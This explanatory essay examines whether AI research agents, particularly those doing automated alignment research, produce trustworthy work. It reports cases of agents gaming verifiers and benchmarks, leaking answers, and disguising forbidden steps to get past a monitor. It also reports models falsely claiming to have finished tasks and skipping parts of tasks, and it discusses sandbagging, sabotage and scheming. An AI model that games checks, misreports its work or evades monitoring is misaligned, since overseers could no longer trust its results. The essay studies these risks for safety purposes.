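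The agents often corrected themselves. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly withdrew or revised their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, which may have reduced the incentive to claim success, although there was no comparison group without that rule.

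One laboratory founded a journal with agents as referees, whose 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, about four cents each. Referees that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions mentioned the limitation. If half of the submissions were broken, an objection from such a referee would raise the probability that a paper was broken from 50% to only 52%.

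Reading the code worked much better. When the referee panel paused, the agent acting as editor examined the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

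A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees' labels were somewhat informative, but almost a quarter of the criticisms that overturned a conclusion had been called minor, and an author who fixed only the major points would have left those flaws in place. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same difficulty in ranking flaws in the six-day runs, but here a test on the data could settle which flaws mattered.

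Rerunning an analysis can miss flaws in the experiment itself. Auditing agents recomputed headline findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. That rules out copying and arithmetic errors, but an experiment with data leakage will produce the same inflated score from the same files. Many of the agents also ran on the same few model families and shared blind spots.

### Errors that no file contradicts

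Agents in the society were much less reliable when they had to say what a result meant. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Some agents mistook thousands of error messages from an overloaded service for a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. The agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. In each case the numbers could match the files perfectly, so to find the mistake, a reviewer has to ask whether the experiment could have detected an effect or whether it measured the right thing.

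The preprint's finding that agents produced more rigorous research than humans, reported in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), is hard to accept at face value. In the blind comparison of 202 agent papers with human preprints, two Gemini models scored the agent papers about two points higher out of ten, both for rigour and for matching claims to evidence. But these judges saw only the text, and in a separate check, all 21 text-only judge configurations failed a basic test with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

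No check supplies a hypothesis the agent never considered. Suppose the classifier can't get past 81% because many photographs are mislabeled. The agent could preregister its test of easy-first ordering, run it correctly and report an honest null result. A reviewer could then reproduce every number without anyone asking about the labels.

The society's work on continual learning, which aims to teach models new tasks without erasing old ones, shows how narrow agents' ideas can be. Maier reports that 20% of 125 agent studies introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. Only 11% of the agent studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76% of the human papers. Most of the agents only diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves.

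The comparison exaggerates the gap because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new methods that beat baselines, while the agent studies had gone through no such selection. In the blind comparison with ordinary preprints, humans led on novelty by only 0.39 points out of ten. But the agents tended to converge on the same ideas. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores followed an early leader instead of exploring alternatives.

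## Can alignment research done by these agents be trusted?

Developers have some reason to trust it when people supply several sound tests and keep one of them hidden from the agents. They have much less reason when no test can settle the question. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its conclusions may decide whether a company releases a more powerful system, so an overclaim here could do far more harm than one about sorting photographs. The argument for concern runs as follows:

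1. Some plans for safe AI rely on roughly human-level systems to do much of the alignment research.
2. Research agents overclaim most when their results are hard to check.
3. Much alignment research is hard to check.
4. Errors in the agents' research may therefore pass unnoticed into decisions about stronger systems.

The personality question that Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent was a safety question, and the expert rejected the agent's paper. That failure was harmless because he could see that the paper was bad, but the argument is about flawed work that looks good enough to act on.

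### Plans that depend on automated research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe using AI agents to do alignment research as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). In the paper's sketch of the plan, developers first confirm that one generation of agents isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Those agents and human researchers then work out how to align the next generation and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy the new generation, which helps to assess its successor. People hand over more of the work with each generation.

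A chain like this fails if any one assessment wrongly clears an unsafe system. If each of ten assessments had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that developers should try very hard to automate this research safely, because once AI speeds up AI development, human safety researchers will be too few and too slow to keep up. His target is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. In his view, building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build this AI. He lists alternatives, such as a long global pause, but considers it unwise to count on them. His plan allows people to keep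 checking the work.

Anthropic has started to test the idea. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company asks whether its language models could help to align themselves.

### Overselling where results are hard to check

Much of the evidence for the second premise is first-hand experience. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects with little supervision. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he reports that the models often left out parts of a task, implied that they had finished and played down problems. He saw this mostly on difficult tasks and on work that a program can't easily check.

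He once asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the tendency of models that learn "A is B" to fail to infer that B is A. The model often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning it. Models usually skipped the parts where they were most likely to fail. When he asked directly whether the model had completed the full instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't.

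Greenblatt also had separate copies of the model review the work. They helped, but write-ups sometimes convinced them that a failed task had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer than honest runs that had achieved more, so a developer who chose safety research based on these reviews might end up with some of the worst work.

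This is one user's account of deliberately pushing two models to their limits, and Anthropic has since replaced both. In April 2026, he estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. He thought it would very likely persist on tasks so hard to check that experts often disagree about the answer.

Other people's impressions differ. In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to the post's mood but not to its specific claims. In the discussion under *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one writer argued that a model that always chased reward would be far more annoying to use than current models are. Another replied that their experience was closer to Greenblatt's.

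Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Because software tests can check code, these figures show how models behave when a task is too hard, not when it is hard to check. Greenblatt's projects were often both too hard and hard to check.

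To separate the two, researchers would need tasks of equal difficulty that differ only in how easily someone can check the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a partial solution, using questions that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't. The non-expert would supervise the agent, and the expert would count the errors the non-expert missed. Without such a test, the second premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal.

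### Which alignment research people can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some projects aim to raise a number, such as a model's score on a test of honesty. Most empirical science needs more interpretation, but researchers can test an interpretation with another experiment or check the mathematics behind it. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, they mostly have to evaluate a claim by thinking and arguing about it, and they often still disagree.

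He counts much of alignment research as empirical science, including the discovery that models trained to write insecure code also start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Such experiments run at the speed of computers, and researchers can look inside the models, so he thinks this work is about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. The hard part is evaluating work such as identifying new threats, choosing an overall strategy and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

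Carlsmith would therefore automate the empirical work first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people catch them with an AI's help. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them.

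His later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), written after he joined Anthropic, adds the worry that an AI might be capable of good philosophy but not disposed to do it.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. The commenter had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. Someone has to work out what each experiment actually measured before the numbers are useful. The record of research agents supports this objection. In the trial with 936 agents, most abstracts about null results presented a non-significant finding as proof of no effect, although the experiments were empirical and easy to rerun.

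Bowkis and colleagues identify two judgments that remain difficult even when every experiment is sound. The first is what the experiments imply about alignment. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful system would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and studies of weaker models. Someone has to judge how much can be inferred from those substitutes about the real system.

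The second is how to combine many results that may share a mistake. A developer might start with even odds that a new model is scheming and then read ten papers, each of which halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But all ten may assume the same theory of how models behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the probability of scheming is about 5% (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%). That is about fifty times the estimate for independent papers, even though a reviewer could find no error in any single paper.

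This problem is worse among agents than among human researchers, because thousands of agents may share the same weights and training data. The third premise therefore holds for the final judgment about whether a system is safe, even if Carlsmith is right that people can check most of the experiments behind that judgment.

### What a reported success is worth

The damage from agents' overclaiming depends on what share of the methods they test work. Suppose researchers have 100 candidate methods for making models safer, and 10 of them work. Agents test them all and report success on 9 of the 10 that work and on 27 of the 90 that fail. Of the 36 successes they report, 9 (25%) are real.

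The agents have been some help, since a method picked at random would work only 10% of the time. Reviewers can improve the success rate if they catch errors that the agents missed. The table assumes that reviewers accept every method that works.

| Review of the reported successes | False successes left | Share of accepted methods that work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 25% |
| One reviewer that shares the agents' blind spots and catches 20% | 21.6 | 29% |
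| One reviewer that catches 80% | 5.4 | 63% |
| Two independent reviewers that each catch 80% | 1.1 | 89% |

Real reviewers also reject some methods that work. A reviewer that caught 80% of false successes but rejected a quarter of the working methods would leave the share at 56% and discard about two real discoveries.

These rates are invented, but they show why the same agent can be trustworthy on one kind of problem and not on another. If 50 of the 100 methods worked, the agents would report 45 real successes and 15 false ones, so 75% of reported successes would be real even without any review. If only one in 100 worked, about 3% would be real. Small improvements to well-understood training methods may resemble the first case. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so proposals for doing that probably resemble the second.

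### Two studies of automated alignment research

Agents can do much better than this when they have something reliable to aim at. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels a set of training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

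PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with all correct labels.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took about 800 agent-hours in total and cost roughly $18,000.

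The agents also found several ways to score well without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked instead of relying on either model's judgment. Some trained a model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next. Others changed a single answer and checked whether the score went up to learn the correct label. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

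Wen and colleagues concede that their test set had in effect become a validation set because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so the 0.97 may be too high. Trying the methods in other settings is a fairer test. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but a second worked on mathematics and not on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the model's own preferences poorly and that a better technique might have worked.

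#### Ten known failures

In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had agents look for ways to train ten bad behaviors out of small open models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and submitted it for scoring.

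The researchers designed the scoring to be hard to game. Each score was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. Agents never saw the test questions, and one additional benchmark was hidden from them completely. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and a monitoring model rejected code that didn't match its written description.

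For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost every condition of Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke such behaviour. When agents worked against only one benchmark instead of several, their gains didn't generalise.

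Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of so many methods biases the figure upwards, and they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

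They also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and made the final decision on each suspected case, so it may have missed cheating that it doesn't recognise as such.

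In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Plans for safe AI would require weaker models to do this kind of work on stronger ones. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score on Petri to 65% with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for Petri, so this result is less convincing than those of the main experiments, which included an independent test.

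#### What people still had to supply

Together, the two studies are good evidence that agents can already do useful alignment research when people can score it. They don't undermine the third premise, because people chose the problems, checked the benchmarks and decided what to hide. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no target to work toward when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

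The second study appears on Anthropic's alignment blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's own title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

A good score also made the agents' narrowness less harmful. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, yet the scores kept rising. Across the ten failures, agents that explored more widely didn't make more progress. In the weak-to-strong study, however, agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few, and they did better when the researchers gave each one a different starting point. On a question without a score, the agents and their supervisors wouldn't find out as quickly that every agent had chosen the wrong direction.

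### Plausible but wrong safety research

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), independent alignment researcher John Wentworth says he thinks wrong answers that look right are a bigger danger than AI systems that plot against people. In the path to disaster he considers typical, which he describes as "slop, not scheming", a company asks a roughly human-level AI how to align a superintelligence. The answer looks fine at first glance, and nobody can test it without building the dangerous system. The company builds the system, and the answer turns out to be wrong.

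An AI could convince researchers that a flawed alignment proposal works without anyone lying. Asking the AI to attack its own proposal may not help, because finding an argument that satisfies a particular group of researchers can be much easier than solving their problem. Wentworth concludes that AI control, the study of how to stay safe even if a model is trying to subvert its developers, addresses only a small part of the risk.

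Buck Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of control research, replied that stopping early systems from sabotaging research or escaping is valuable enough to deserve a substantial share of the field's effort. He also supports work on getting good research out of models that aren't scheming. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had traced their disagreement to how likely scheming is in early systems and how hard it would be to fix, but that they hadn't yet debated those questions.

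A company could make rapid progress on capabilities with the same agents that were misleading it about safety, if capabilities research is easier to check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it usually has clear targets and quick feedback. If 90 out of 100 ideas for a faster or smarter model are worthless, the company can use a benchmark to discard them and keep the other ten. This is a reply to another objection, raised in the discussion under *Anti slop interventions*, that if the AI's safety ideas only sound good, its ideas for making itself more intelligent will also only sound good, and the company will never reach superintelligence.

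#### Human science makes mistakes too

Human researchers also publish many false findings, and science has advanced anyway. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists had little evidence for it, and they eventually gave it up because of experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. A field that keeps retesting its claims can still advance when only 25% of its reported successes are real, because later experiments will expose the false ones.

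Alignment researchers may not get that chance when it matters most. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, a company could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This reply is strongest for decisions about releasing a system. It is weaker for everyday alignment experiments, which researchers can repeat as often as they like and which mostly use models too weak to do much harm.

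Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents' research errors to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because training on human approval doesn't remove the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much research that people may review it too quickly.

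So far, these are mostly predictions. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying their agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have, although they expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. The research agenda *Agenda reflection testing automated alignment* (2026) warns that such successes could make people complacent just as the stakes rise.

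### Honest error and deliberate sabotage

Readers may not be able to tell from a finished paper whether a mistake was deliberate. Suppose an agent tests a new model for honesty and reports that the model behaved well in all 500 scenarios, but the scenarios were too easy to reveal a problem. The agent may have misjudged their difficulty, favoured scenarios that would give a clean result, or chosen them to protect the new model. The paper, code and data could be identical in each case. Every number would be true, and the paper would pass an integrity check.

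The run log might contain a clue to the agent's motive, but it can't prove what the motive was. An agent could also sabotage research by withholding a good idea, a tactic known as sandbagging. The paper would then contain no mistake.

Auditing a sample of papers can show how common honest mistakes are, but it can easily miss sabotage. Suppose agents write 200 papers, and auditors examine a random 20 closely enough to find any flaw. If 20 of the 200 papers contain honest mistakes, the auditors have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. They can then estimate the error rate and decide how much to rely on the rest. A saboteur needs to spoil only the one paper that matters, and the auditors have a 10% chance of picking it. Carlsmith makes a similar point about code review, which may be good enough to catch an employee's innocent bugs but not the ones the employee is trying to hide.

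Frontier models have sabotaged code and mislabelled data in staged tests, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. These tests show that models can do this under particular conditions, but not how often they do it in real research. Greenblatt saw a great deal of overselling but doesn't think it was intentional sabotage, and Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden experiments in the logs they read.

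#### How much distrust each explanation calls for

If agents overclaim because they assess their own work poorly, a fairly simple remedy is to ignore their confidence and have someone else, or even a fresh copy of the model, review the work. In the example of the 100 methods, this reviewer could be the one that catches 80% of false successes, so that 63% of the remaining claimed successes are real.

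If agents lack research judgment, a fresh copy will lack it too, so it would be closer to the reviewer that catches 20% and leaves the share at 29%. A user could still rely on the agent's numbers after confirming that they match its files, but would need human experts or an independent test to decide what the numbers mean.

An agent that has learned to appear successful deserves less trust, because its record on inspected work is a poor guide to the rest of its work. Suppose it falsely reports success on 10% of failing methods when it expects someone to rerun the experiment, and on 30% when it doesn't. If 10 of every 100 methods work, about 50% of its reported successes would be right when it expects a rerun, and about 25% when it doesn't. Measuring the lower figure would require unannounced inspections.

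Such an agent may still be useful. Greenblatt's models usually admitted that they hadn't finished when he asked, so asking directly can recover some of what a report leaves out. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying a model's preferences when this is easy, such as by giving it a high score, so that it has less reason to spoil its safety work to get one. It also warns that the model might then try less hard.

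Sabotage calls for the most distrust, because the agent would be trying to get past every check. An agent that only wants approval doesn't care whether the next model is safe, so it would exaggerate evidence of danger as readily as evidence of safety if its graders rewarded that. Researchers could therefore look for signs of sabotage in the errors across many papers. If the errors consistently favour releasing the agent's successor, even when graders reward finding problems, sabotage becomes a more plausible explanation.
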